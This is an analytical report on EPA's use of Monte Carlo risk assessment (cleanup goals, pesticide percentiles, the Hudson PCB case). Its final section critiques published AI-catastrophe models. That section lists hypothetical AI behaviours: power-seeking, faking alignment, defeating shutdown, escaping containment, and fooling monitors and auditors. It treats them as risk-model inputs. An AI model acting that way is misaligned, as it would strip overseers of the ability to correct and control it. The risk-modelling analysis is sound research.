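Once a manager decides that a risk is unacceptable, the assessor calculates a preliminary remediation goal, the concentration at which the risk to the chosen person would meet the target. One method is to solve the exposure equation for concentration, which gives an acceptable concentration for each simulated person. The most exposed people need the cleanest soil, so the 95th percentile of risk corresponds to the 5th percentile of acceptable concentrations. This method works only if the concentration and the target risk are both single numbers,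 because of the problem Ferson described with running simulations backwards.

EPA therefore prefers to run the simulation forwards several times, lowering the concentration until the chosen percentile of risk is acceptable. In one example, the target is a 95th percentile hazard index of 1. Concentrations of 1,500, 1,000, 500 and 200 parts per million give values of 2.25, 1.50, 0.75 and 0.30, so the cleanup goal is about 660 parts per million.

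This goal usually applies to the average concentration, so some of the soil can stay above it. EPA describes a 12-acre industrial site with chromium in the soil, where landscape workers move around the whole area. The upper confidence limit on the average was 93 milligrams per kilogram, and it had to fall to 33 to bring the 95th percentile of risk to 100 in a million. Replacing the soil wherever chromium exceeded 100 milligrams per kilogram would achieve this and affect about 15% of the site. Treating 33 as the maximum for every spot would affect about 40%. The manager chose the smaller cleanup after a toxicologist advised that brief exposure to 100 milligrams per kilogram would not harm the workers.

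The final cleanup level may differ from the preliminary goal, because the manager also considers cost, feasibility and whether the community accepts the plan. At a former nuclear site, the goal based on the 95th percentile was 200 picocuries of plutonium per gram of soil (a picocurie is a unit of radioactivity). Residents objected that the assessor had underestimated how often and for how long people were exposed, and their figures would have led to a goal of 75. The manager found that the extra cleanup was affordable and, instead of paying for a survey of local habits, offered a goal based on the 99th percentile, which the residents quickly accepted.

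This avoided further delay but didn't settle the disagreement. The residents doubted that the curve was right, and the manager responded by choosing a different point on the same curve. Nobody found out whether the new goal matched the residents' actual exposure.

### How sure does the manager want to be?

With a two-dimensional simulation, the manager also chooses how confident to be that the chosen percentile is below the level of concern. EPA gives an example with four areas of a site, each with a 90% interval for the 95th percentile of the hazard index. Two of the intervals are narrow and show that one area is safe and another is not. The other two are wide. In those areas the 95th percentile is probably above 1, but more data might change the decision.

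EPA also plots the risk for a range of plutonium goals, with a hypothetical level of concern of 10 in a million. The numbers no longer match the story about the nuclear site, but readers can still use them to compare the two choices.

| Percentile of people | Estimate of that percentile | Goal (picocuries per gram) |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | Central | 100 or 125 (EPA gives both) |
| 95th | Central | 75 |
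| 99.9th | Central | Below 25 |
| 95th | Upper end of the 90% interval | 25 |
| 95th | Lower end of the 90% interval | 250 |

Moving to a higher percentile protects people with more unusual exposures, while using the upper end of the interval protects against error in the estimate. Only the second choice would apply to a single event that affected everyone equally. EPA recommends a starting percentile but no starting level of confidence. It suggests that a tenfold range, such as 25 to 250, may be too wide for setting a goal without further work.

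A one-dimensional simulation usually includes a choice about confidence too, because the assessor uses an upper confidence limit for the average concentration. At the hypothetical wildlife refuge, this limit was 3.6 times the sample average, while the 99.9th percentile of risk was 3.3 times the 90th. Using the confidence limit therefore affected the result more than moving from the 90th to the 99.9th percentile, the full width of EPA's range.

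### Why the pesticide program starts at the 99.9th percentile

EPA's pesticide office uses Monte Carlo analysis to estimate how much of a pesticide people eat in a single day. EPA's *Choosing a Percentile of Acute Dietary Exposure* (2000) explains that the office generally compares the 99.9th percentile with a safe daily dose, which is usually at least 100 times lower than the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. If the percentile is above the safe dose, staff check whether a few unusual diets or residue measurements are responsible. Canada's Pest Management Regulatory Agency adopted the policy in *Choosing a Percentile of Acute Dietary Exposure as a Threshold of Concern* (2003).

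The office chose such a high percentile partly because the inputs are realistic. It used the 95th percentile with its older method, which assumed that farmers treated all of every permitted crop and that all of it contained the maximum legal residue. Its Monte Carlo runs use measured residues and, where available, the share of the crop that farmers actually treat. The table compares the two methods for one widely used pesticide, with exposure as a percentage of the safe dose.

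| Group | 95th percentile, older assumptions | 99.9th percentile, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| US population | 770% | 50% |
| Children aged 1 to 6 | 1,610% | 67% |
| Men aged 20 and over | 480% | 55% |

According to EPA, the Monte Carlo figure is almost always the lower one, so moving to the 99.9th percentile did not make the test stricter overall. Readers can learn little from a percentile about how cautious an assessment is unless they also know how cautious the inputs are.

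The size of the population was another reason. If the 99.9th percentile equalled the safe dose, about 270,000 of the 270 million people then living in the United States would exceed that dose on any given day. If the 95th percentile equalled it, 13.5 million would. Among 1,000 residents near a Superfund site, the numbers would be 1 and 50.

The two programs also rank exposure over different periods. A Superfund simulation usually ranks people by long-term exposure, so the same people stay above the 95th percentile for years. The pesticide simulation ranks exposure from a single day's food, so somebody above the 99.9th percentile today will probably be below it tomorrow. On average, a person would exceed the safe dose once every two to three years if EPA regulated at the 99.9th percentile, and once every 20 days if it regulated at the 95th.

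The disadvantage is that the 99.9th percentile depends on the sparsest data. EPA's Superfund guidance warns that estimates this far out may be "neither accurate nor plausible". The food survey that the pesticide office was using in 2000 had complete records for only 202 infants, covering 606 days, so on average fewer than one of those days would be in the top 0.1%. EPA replied that an infant who eats an ordinary amount of unusually contaminated food can also be near the top. It found that extreme diets were unlikely to control the result, and that 1,000 repetitions usually gave answers within 1 to 3% of each other. This agreement shows only that the simulation's sampling error was small, since every repetition used the same 202 infants. EPA was about to switch to a survey with 1,486 infants.

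### Too protective or not protective enough?

EPA asked for public comments on the policy in 1999. Several comments in EPA's *Responses to Public Comments* (2000) called for the 90th or 95th percentile. One said that a person who ate a whole stalk of bananas would have more to fear from the bananas than from the pesticide. EPA answered that people do binge, especially children, and that the food should still be safe for them. Another comment said that shoe manufacturers don't make every size because serving the last few per cent of customers costs too much, and that EPA should weigh costs and benefits in the same way. EPA replied that the law did not allow this, because it required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from residues in food.

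Other critics argued that the 99.9th percentile was too uncertain to use. EPA answered that a lower percentile would allow more people to exceed the safe dose by an unknown amount, so the agency might have to add another safety factor. That is a good reason not to simply lower the percentile, but it doesn't make the estimate of the 99.9th percentile more accurate.

Environmental groups objected that the policy was too lenient. The Environmental Working Group called a policy "inherently flawed if it protects less than 100 percent of the population". Another commenter pointed out that 0.1% of American children aged six and under was about 23,000 children. Critics also complained that EPA assessed one pesticide at a time, even though a child might eat several related ones in a day. EPA replied that the safe dose had a large margin built in, that most people who exceeded it would do so only slightly,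 and that the policy was a first step towards assessing combined exposures.

The Natural Resources Defense Council later challenged EPA's approval of residues of the insecticide imidacloprid on blueberries. EPA had used the 95th percentile, and the group said that this left the other 5% of people unprotected. In a May 2004 order, EPA answered that it used the percentile to estimate the whole population's exposure, not to limit protection to part of it. EPA had assumed that every crop covered by the approval contained the maximum legal residue, so the 95th percentile was a large overestimate.

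This answer is convincing for imidacloprid, but less so when the inputs are realistic. EPA acknowledged in 2000 that any percentile below the 100th could leave some people above the safe dose, so choosing a percentile is partly a decision about whom to protect. EPA told commenters that the choice involved "societal values" as well as science.

At a Superfund site, the level of concern can matter more than the percentile. EPA's range for acceptable cancer risk runs from 1 to 100 in a million, while the 99.9th percentile of the distribution at the start of this discussion is only about three times the 90th. With a distribution of that shape, keeping the 90th percentile below 10 in a million would keep the 99.9th below about 30 in a million, which protects everybody better than keeping the 99.9th below 100 in a million.

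## How often has EPA used probabilistic assessment since 1997?

Nobody seems to have published a count of EPA's probabilistic assessments, or of the Superfund cleanup decisions that relied on one. The closest substitute is EPA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014), a white paper with 16 case studies. EPA chose them to illustrate the methods, so they indicate which offices have used them but not how often. EPA also cites a 2007 paper by Lester and colleagues, who found more than 20 applications since 2000, some of them by EPA.

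### The case studies

Eleven of the case studies concern human health and five concern ecology. Three projects appear twice, so there are really 13.

| EPA office | Projects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 4 | Residues in food; combined exposure to related pesticides; deaths of birds; children's contact with arsenic-treated wood (with the research office) |
| Research | 3 | Airborne pollution of an estuary; the condition of the nation's waters; stream ecology |
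| Air | 2 | Exposure to ozone; deaths from fine particles (with the research office) |
| Water | 1 | A parasite in drinking water |
| Superfund | 1 | PCBs in the Hudson River |
| Region 3 | 1 | Exposure to fine particles in Philadelphia (with the research office) |
| Policy | 1 | Sea-level rise |

Two of the research office's projects are not probabilistic risk assessments in the usual sense. The estuary study multiplies single numbers to estimate how much of the pollution comes from the air, and the study of the nation's waters is a random survey with no model of risk. Of the other 11 projects, only one concerns a Superfund site, although EPA wrote its most detailed guidance for Superfund.

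EPA acknowledges that its use of probabilistic assessment "varies greatly within programs, offices and regions". It considers Monte Carlo methods fairly well developed at the agency but says it has done much less with them on health effects. An exception was the water office's two-dimensional simulation of the parasite *Cryptosporidium*. It included uncertainty about the relationship between dose and infection, which an analysis of exposure alone would have missed and which turned out to be the most critical part of the model.

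EPA released a draft of the white paper, *Using Probabilistic Methods to Enhance the Role of Risk Analysis in Decision-Making*, in 2009. The agency wanted the draft and its companion summary to "catalyze" use of the methods, according to EPA's page on the 2010 peer review. Five outside experts, chaired by Scott Ferson, reviewed the draft in May 2010, and EPA published the final version in 2014 with the same 16 case studies. EPA softened some of the wording, changing its statement that "most" of its program offices and regions had used some form of probabilistic method to "many". The draft was also meant to explain how EPA could achieve "broader use" of the methods, a phrase missing from the final statement of purpose. These may be only editorial changes, but nothing in the final version suggests that use spread quickly between 2009 and 2014.

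The white paper lists seven National Academies reports, published from 1989 to 2013, that recommended EPA analyse variability or uncertainty better. The 2009 report advised choosing the level of detail in tiers, as Superfund guidance already did. The 2013 report recommended that EPA account for uncertainty in the other factors behind its decisions as well as in health risks. This repeated advice suggests that EPA had not fully adopted the methods, but doesn't show to what extent it had.

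### The Hudson River

General Electric's factories in upstate New York released PCBs into the Hudson for decades. EPA's *Executive Summary Human Health Risk Assessment* (1999) estimates the risks if nobody cleaned up the upper river or restricted fishing. Eating fish was by far the largest source of risk. For the reasonable maximum exposure, EPA assumed that a person ate 51 half-pound fish meals a year and fished the river for 40 years, and that cooking removed none of the PCBs. For an average angler, it assumed about six meals a year for 12 years, and that cooking removed 20% of the PCBs.

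The Monte Carlo analysis simulated anglers from the age of ten. They differed in how much fish they ate, which species they ate, how long they kept fishing over their lives, how much they weighed and how they cooked the fish. EPA thought it had too little information for a two-dimensional analysis, so it instead ran the simulation with 72 combinations of input distributions and assumptions, each time with 10,000 anglers. The table gives the results as added cancer risk per million and as a hazard index for harms other than cancer.

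| Percentile | Cancer risk: low estimate | Base case | High estimate | Hazard index: low estimate | Base case | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 10 | 60 | 400 | 2 | 11 | 51 |
| 90th | 70 | 500 | 2,000 | 5 | 31 | 117 |
| 95th | 100 | 900 | 3,000 | 11 | 82 | 233 |
| 99th | 300 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 19 | 136 | 366 |

The point estimate of cancer risk was 1,000 in a million, close to the 95th percentile of the base case. The point estimate of the hazard index was 116, between the 95th and 99th percentiles. In *Human Health and Ecological Risks*, an appendix to EPA's latest five-year review of the site, Olsen and DeBofsky (2025) conclude that this close agreement gave the agency more confidence in the point estimates behind its cleanup decision.

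The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both calculations used the same main angler survey, forecasts of PCBs in fish and toxicity values, and an error in any of these would affect both. The comparison does show that EPA's combination of high and average inputs produced an estimate about where the agency wanted it. This is less clear for the revised hazard index of 104, which Olsen and DeBofsky also place between the 95th and 99th percentiles, because that figure is for a young child and the 1999 simulation began at age ten. The revised figure for an adult was 65, which falls between the 90th and 95th percentiles of the 1999 results.

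The simulation did not change the decision, which is unsurprising because a manager could have chosen any percentile in EPA's recommended range and still found the risk unacceptable. EPA's level of concern for the hazard index is 1. About 95% of the simulated anglers had an index above 1 in the base case, and more than half did in the low estimate. In 2002 EPA chose to dredge part of the riverbed and then let the river recover naturally. It based its objectives, including a goal of 0.05 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram of fish, on the reasonable maximum exposure. The cleanup took six years and cost $1.7 billion, according to Fox Business' *GE to EPA*.

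Probabilistic work did affect one input, the exposure duration. Assessors usually assume that exposure ends when a person moves house, but an angler can move and keep fishing the same river. EPA combined census data with the angler survey to get a distribution of how long anglers fish the river, and took the 12- and 40-year durations from it. Both were longer than the defaults based on residence, which made the point estimates more cautious.

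### General Electric's objections

General Electric wanted a more elaborate simulation. Before the peer review in May 2000, its Hudson program manager sent a reviewer a consultant's critique (Haggard 2000). The main complaint was that EPA had refused to use microexposure modelling, which can simulate changes in people's habits over time. The consultant cited surveys in which 30% of anglers did not fish every year and only a quarter had fished in each of the previous six years. EPA replied that averaging large meals with small ones would hide the people who always eat a lot of fish.

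General Electric's objection was reasonable, because a simulation that fixes people's habits for life will exaggerate the highest long-term exposures if heavy fish eaters often cut back later. But the size of the effect was uncertain. Haggard's consultant relied partly on Ted Simon's study of Lake Hartwell, where microexposure modelling gave risks about a tenth of those from the other methods. Simon attributed the difference to the method's ability to account for falling PCB concentrations, but EPA's Hudson simulation already used forecasts of those concentrations. Even a tenfold reduction would have left the base-case hazard index at about 8 at the 95th percentile.

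The company also said that it could not reproduce the analysis, although EPA's own policy requires that such analyses be reproducible. EPA had sent it supplementary information, including formulas, two days after it asked (EPA 1999). The consultant replied that the formulas were not enough without an explanation of the model's structure and how EPA had chosen and checked the inputs. Residents would presumably have had more trouble than a company with specialist consultants.

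Another objection concerned the middle section of the river, where EPA decided that a simulation was "not warranted" because PCB concentrations were lower than upstream. This reasoning is odd, since the point estimates there were still above the level of concern. Under the tier rules, a simulation is most useful when the risk is close enough to that level that the simulation could change the answer, and lower concentrations bring the risk closer to it.

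EPA and General Electric disagreed less about the river itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found in *Information Regarding EPA's Cleanup Decision Process on the Hudson River Site* (2000) that the two sides' models of PCB levels had similar structures and gave broadly comparable results. GAO reviewed the models and EPA's handling of scientific comments, but not how often the agency used probabilistic methods.

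### The Housatonic River

General Electric also contaminated the Housatonic River, which flows through Massachusetts and Connecticut. EPA's assessment there used both Monte Carlo analysis and probability bounds, and Ferson contributed to the agency's *Responsiveness Summary to Public Comments on New Information* (Walsh, Sevold and colleagues, 2005).

A legal settlement required the assessment and an independent peer review. EPA issued a draft in June 2003, and seven reviewers discussed it that November. The agency responded to them in March 2004, published a revised version in February 2005, took public comments for 45 days, and finished in June 2005. Review took up most of this time, and would have taken a while even for a point estimate. General Electric had to take the assessment's conclusions into account when proposing goals for EPA to review, but the assessment did not set a cleanup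 level.

Some of the most important doubts were about the sampling rather than the simulation. Connecticut's environmental agency complained that EPA had used only 28 sediment samples for 72 miles of river, or about one every two and a half miles, and that many came from stony stretches where PCBs were unlikely to have settled. EPA declined to answer most of this because it was accepting comments only on new material, but said it had enough data to conclude that eating fish from the Connecticut part of the river posed an unacceptable risk.

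The risk estimates also depended on the toxicity method. PCBs are a mixture, and an assessor can estimate their cancer risk from the total amount or from the components that act like dioxin. Walsh and colleagues report that, for people using the floodplain for recreation, the dioxin method would give a risk 4.6 times as high as the total-PCB method where the soil contained 1 milligram of PCBs per kilogram, but a slightly lower risk at 100 milligrams per kilogram. EPA presented the two estimates separately, as the National Research Council had recommended for rival models.

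### Where the methods became routine

EPA's pesticide office routinely uses probabilistic assessment. Until 1998 it relied on an older, more cautious method, and then it adopted the Dietary Exposure Evaluation Model, which produces results for the whole population and 26 subgroups. Staff can reuse the same model and food survey for many pesticides. The office also used the model to assess combined exposure to organophosphorus pesticides, a group of related insecticides.

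Probabilistic assessment often changes the result here. The widely used pesticide described earlier would have failed the test under the old assumptions, but it passed in the simulation. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to supply better residue data and EPA a strong reason to keep using the model.

Air-quality work has similar advantages. EPA's Air Pollutants Exposure model simulates people's short-term exposure to ozone and separates variability from uncertainty. The Philadelphia study used microexposure modelling, the technique EPA rejected for the Hudson, to add up simulated people's exposure to particles as they moved through homes, offices, schools, shops and vehicles. EPA has also adapted a four-tier scheme from the World Health Organization for the risk and exposure assessments behind its national air standards. Because the agency reviews those standards repeatedly, it can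 reuse much of the work.

### Why the methods did not spread further

The extra work involved explains much of this pattern. EPA says that probabilistic assessments take substantially more time and effort than standard ones, but that some complex models have served many assessments. EPA can use one pesticide model for many decisions, while a Superfund assessor often has to start again with local data on fish, soil and people's habits, perhaps for a single decision. But the extra work can't explain why EPA would avoid a simulation at a site like the Hudson, where the analysis would cost very little compared with the cleanup.

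A better explanation for large sites may be that a simulation seldom changes the answer. At a heavily contaminated or nearly clean site, the point estimate is usually enough. The Hudson fits this explanation, but one site is weak evidence, and EPA may have picked it as a case study partly because the two methods agreed. A better test would be to review a sample of cleanup decisions and count how many had point estimates close enough to the level of concern for a simulation to matter.

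Skills and habit also limit EPA's use of probabilistic assessment. EPA staff know how to do standard assessments and have defaults for most inputs. Decisions are usually yes or no, and some officials think this leaves no room for a range of risks. EPA admits it lacks a clear institutional understanding of how to use probabilistic results in decisions. It cites a 1993 survey in which many senior EPA managers could interpret information about uncertainty if analysts presented it in a way that suited their needs. In a 2006 survey of former EPA officials, most had difficulty with the usual scientific presentations of uncertainty. The surveys covered different questions, so they don't show that managers got worse, but they suggest that training only the analysts would not be enough.

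Poulter warned that a judge might be less willing to uphold a costly rule if the agency presented its risk estimate as uncertain. She cited a 1983 case in which a federal appeals court overturned a ban on a type of foam insulation. The estimated cancer risk ranged from zero to 51 in a million, and the court said that precise estimates require precise data. But EPA notes that outside parties have also challenged it for failing to analyse uncertainty fully. Poulter also cited the researchers Kimberly Thompson and John Graham, who thought fear of lawsuits might deter managers but was probably unfounded.

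The effect of distrust of industry is harder to judge. Companies that pay for cleanups have promoted these methods, and EPA warns its managers about "potential misuses and obfuscations". Some opposition was unrelated to who paid for the work. Poulter cites Bernard Goldstein, who argued that routine numerical analysis of uncertainty would waste resources and add confusion to an already complex process. At the Hudson, EPA ran the simulation itself, and the company complained. The agency says that involving residents early and presenting the results carefully improved public acceptance.

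### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "gold standard science", which directs federal agencies to use science that is reproducible, transparent and explicit about error and uncertainty. It also discourages them from relying on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions unless those assumptions are legally required or otherwise relevant. This could encourage EPA to use more simulations, since a distribution shows how unusual a combination of cautious inputs is. But an agency can also respond to uncertainty by giving no estimate, as EPA did in January 2026 when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles.

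In July 2025 EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development and create a smaller science office. The research office took part in six of the 13 projects in the 2014 white paper and employed two of the three co-chairs of the panel that wrote it. The pesticide and air offices can probably keep running their established models without the research office. New methods are more at risk, including work on dose-response, the area that EPA said in 2014 most needed further research and discussion. EPA's web page *Probabilistic Risk Assessment White Paper and Supporting Documents*, last updated in June 2025, still lists the 2014 white paper as the current version.

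## Do published models of AI catastrophe meet EPA's conditions?

None of four prominent models of AI catastrophe meets all of EPA's conditions. The models do fairly well on disclosure but badly on dependence between inputs, and their analysts based almost every number on judgment. EPA's policy doesn't govern such models, and its eighth condition concerns toxicity values, which they don't use, so this section compares them with the other seven.

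### The four models

The oldest model is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first drafted in 2021 while he was an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic situation. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

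| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems, which don't seek power in unintended ways, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
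| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate a year later to more than 10%. He doesn't seem to have published the revised premises, so readers can't tell which ones he changed.

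Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) was an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the risk at 15%. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a similar six-step chain, assuming that somebody builds human-level AI. A computer picked one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The headline result was 1.6%, and more than half the simulated results were below 3%.

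In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) turned Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model in Analytica. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report, whose median overall estimate was about 9%. The model can also fit a curve to the reviewers' differing estimates, and users can then give weight to broader considerations, such as how well people have predicted transformative technologies in the past. The model therefore has no single headline result.

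The newest of the four is a June 2026 preprint built around a bow-tie diagram. Its analysts estimate a 12.8% probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

| Condition | Carlsmith | Bates | MTAIR | Bow-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and scope | Met | Partly: respondents understood "alignment" differently | Mostly: users choose the date | Partly: compares loss of control with extinction |
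| 2. Documentation | Met for the 5%, not for the later figure | Mostly: public spreadsheet | Met: anyone can open and run it | Partly: every input published, many poorly sourced |
| 3. Sensitivity analysis | Partly: some alternative scenarios | Partly: other data and a shorter chain | Partly: users can change any input | Partly: leaves out an influential group |
| 4. Dependence | Partly: probabilities are conditional | No, but discusses the problem | No: treats estimates as independent | No, but states the assumption |
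| 5. Distributions | None to describe | Mostly | Mostly | Partly: little support for the ranges |
| 6. Numerical stability | Not applicable | Probably: 5,000 draws | Partly: visible sampling noise, which its makers explain | Mostly: checked with a second program |
| 7. Point estimate | It is one | Met: 18.7% | Met | No separate one |

Carlsmith's calculation uses a single number for each of its six inputs, so it is not a probabilistic risk assessment in EPA's sense. But it handles one kind of dependence better than the later models do. His 40% for the fifth premise, for example, assumes that the first four are true, so he can multiply the probabilities without treating the premises as independent. The calculation doesn't show how unsure he was about each number, or whether an error in one would probably come with an error in another.

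An analyst could fix most of the failures in the table, but EPA's proviso about "adequate supporting data and credible assumptions" is harder to meet. There is some evidence on what AI companies can build and want to build, but nobody has observed an AI system succeed or fail at disempowering humanity. A reviewer could cite the proviso to reject any of these models, even after repairs, though it doesn't automatically rule them out.

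### Rebuilding the bow-tie calculation

A bow-tie diagram has an undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left may prevent the event, and barriers on the right may limit the damage. The 2026 model has six threats on the left, each with two or three barriers. The probability of each path to loss of control is

path probability = threat probability × failure probability of each barrier

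and the analysts add the six paths together. They published a lowest, most likely and highest value for every input, which makes it possible to check their work. The table uses the most likely values.

| Threat | Probability of the threat | Failure probabilities of its barriers | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that repeatedly improves itself | 15% | 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 0.50 × 0.55 × 0.40 | 2.0% |
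| AI that only pretends to be aligned | 20% | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 | 2.7% |
| AI whose values nobody can change any more | 12% | 0.55 × 0.50 × 0.45 | 1.5% |
| AI that defeats shutdown | 14% | 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.40 | 2.2% |
| Malicious use | 10% | 0.45 × 0.55 | 2.5% |
| Total, before rounding | | | 12.4% |

This total is the point estimate that EPA asks for in its seventh condition. It is slightly below the simulated median because several threat distributions have longer tails on the high side.

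The simulation gives each of the 23 inputs a triangular distribution and draws them independently. The next table shows how much the result depends on that independence.

| Assumption | Probability of losing control |
|---|---|
| Every input at its lowest value | 4.3% |
| Every input at its highest value | 30.1% |
| Published 90% interval | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| 90% interval, all inputs independent | 11.1% to 14.8% |
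| 90% interval, each repeated barrier drawn once | 10.7% to 15.2% |
| 90% interval, all inputs moving together | 6.4% to 23.5% |

The published interval is a little narrower than the published inputs imply. Sampling error in a run of 1,000 draws would rarely produce a gap that large, so the simulation may have used slightly different inputs.

The interval is narrow mainly because independent errors cancel. When one barrier's failure probability comes out high in a draw, another's usually comes out low, and adding the six paths together smooths the result further. The analysts describe the narrow interval as a sign of robustness, but splitting the same threats into twelve paths with independent inputs would have made it even narrower without adding any information about AI.

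Independence is hard to defend even inside the model, because four barriers appear on more than one path. Controls on computing power are a barrier against self-improvement, power-seeking and defeated shutdown, and the analysts give them the same range each time. Uncertainty about how well these controls work should therefore affect all three paths in the same direction. Drawing one value for each repeated barrier and using it on every path corrects this and widens the interval modestly. General optimism or pessimism has a much larger effect. Somebody who underestimates how well AI systems can deceive people will probably underestimate the failure rates of monitoring, safety audits and alignment training together. The range from 6.4% to 23.5% is the extreme case, and a defensible interval would be somewhere between it and the one that assumes independence.

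The barrier failures themselves can also be correlated, even if an analyst knows each failure rate exactly. The model multiplies the failure rates on each path, which also assumes independence. But an AI that can fool its monitors may be able to fool its auditors for the same reason. If the failures on each path overlapped as much as possible, the most likely values would give a total of about 38% instead of 12.4%. That is an upper bound rather than a forecast, but the analysts' 90% interval doesn't account for any tendency of barriers to fail together.

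The analysts add the paths by assuming that the six threats are mutually exclusive, so that no two happen together. This is cautious, because the total would be lower if the threats overlapped. But the highest values for the six threats add up to 128%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. Even in the ordinary simulation, the total exceeds 100% in about 9% of draws. The descriptions of the threats also overlap, since an AI that seeks power would have good reason to pretend to be aligned and to resist shutdown.

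### What the sensitivity tests missed

The analysts tested sensitivity by moving one group of inputs at a time to its lowest and highest values. Moving all six threats together changed the result from 12.8% to as little as 8.2% or as much as 17.9%. This range is much wider than their 90% interval, even though every barrier stays at its base value. The two results don't contradict each other, because the interval assumes that the threats are independent and the test moves them together. If the threat estimates share a common error, the wider range better represents the uncertainty.

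The test ranked the threats first and alignment techniques second. That ranking depends partly on how the analysts grouped the inputs, because they varied all the threats at once but divided the barriers into several groups. Varying all 17 preventive barriers together, with the threats at their most likely values, gives a range of 6.6% to 20.8%, which is wider than the range for the threats.

The test also omitted some barriers. Under the model's own inputs, controls on computing power would have changed the result by about 11.5% of its value in each direction, slightly more than the 10.5% for alignment techniques. A policymaker reading the published chart would instead conclude that alignment techniques are the most influential barrier. The difference is too small to matter much given the quality of the inputs, but a chart that omits the most influential barrier is a poor guide to priorities.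 Tools for interpreting and monitoring AI systems, also omitted, would have ranked above governance and shutdown mechanisms.

### Where the inputs come from

The model's greatest strength is an appendix that lists a source and a note for every input. This comes close to what EPA asks for in Principle 6, that analysts be explicit about judgment. The appendix also shows how weak the support is, because for 12 of the 23 inputs behind the 12.8%, the analysts write that they found no direct quote for the number and inferred it.

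For example, the analysts set the probability that an AI escapes a contained environment at 50% to 70%, partly because of informal experiments in which one person played an AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. Those experiments tested whether one human guard could be persuaded, so they provide little information on how often a future AI would break out of a secured computer system. A range of 20 percentage points implies much more knowledge than that.

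At least one input seems to be inverted. The note on controls over who may use advanced AI cites a source for the claim that they prevent about 45% of proliferation. That would make their failure rate 55%, but the model uses 45%. Correcting this raises the most likely total from 12.4% to 13.0%. Several barriers on the right side of the diagram also have an effectiveness of 45% or 55% entered as a failure rate. These errors are small, and readers can find them only because the analysts documented their work.

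The analysts also compare their result with published estimates of existential risk, including Carlsmith's, and take the agreement as support. This is partly circular, because they used the same estimates to choose their inputs. The comparison also mixes two outcomes. Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, while 12.8% is the probability of losing control, which in this model need not be catastrophic. The closest match to Carlsmith's outcome is the consequence that covers extinction and disempowerment. Its three barriers all fail with a probability of 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.50, or about 23%, so its overall probability in the model is 12.8% × 23%, or about 2.9%.

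Experts disagree far more than the interval suggests. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares language models' answers with those 1,321 AI researchers gave to the same question. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The language models' answers averaged 10.2%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because different models learn from much of the same text.

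### A severity score on the wrong scale

The bow-tie model also has a score for expected severity, from 1 to 10. The published value is 1.85, which the analysts describe as conditional on loss of control. They conclude that barriers would limit the damage in most cases even after humans lost control. But the formula in their methods section multiplies everything by the probability of losing control in the first place:

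expected severity = sum of (probability of losing control × barrier failures × severity of the consequence)

With the most likely values, the barrier failures and severities alone add up to 14.1. Multiplying by 12.8% gives 1.80, close to the published 1.85. The published figure is therefore an unconditional score, and it is low mainly because, in the model, there is an 87% probability that nobody loses control.

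The conditional score would be 14.1, above the maximum of the ten-point scale, because the formula adds the scores of consequences that can occur together. The average severity of a consequence that gets past its barriers is about 8.7. A reader who relied on the published label would conclude that losing control of AI is a minor problem, although the inputs imply that it is a major one.

The score's interval is also too narrow. It extends about 6% either side of the middle, while the probability of losing control varies by about 12%. Multiplying that probability by another independent uncertain quantity should increase the relative spread. The simulation may have held the probability of losing control fixed when it calculated the severity.

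The analysts compare 12.8% with a risk of 1 in a million, which regulators often treat as negligible. They cite EPA's 1989 Superfund guidance for that level, but it applies to one person's added lifetime risk of cancer from a contaminated site. A 12.8% probability of a single event that affects everybody is a different kind of risk, though it would be alarming by almost any standard. The preprint doesn't cite EPA's 1997 policy on Monte Carlo analysis.

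### Does a long chain bias the answer?

Carlsmith, Bates and MTAIR all use a chain in which every step has to happen. The main danger of this method is what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. A person who breaks an event into many steps may be reluctant to give any of them a probability close to 100%, or may forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Small errors then compound. If the correct probability for each of six steps is 95%, the probability of all six is 74%, but somebody who cautiously says 80% for each step gets 26%.

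The direction of the bias depends on how the analyst frames the question. Suppose another analyst lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and the same cautious person gives each of them 80%. The probability of survival is then 26%, and that of catastrophe is 74%. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes this kind of objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that Carlsmith frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when people should be thinking about how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks this framing may have biased Carlsmith, the reviewers and readers towards low estimates.

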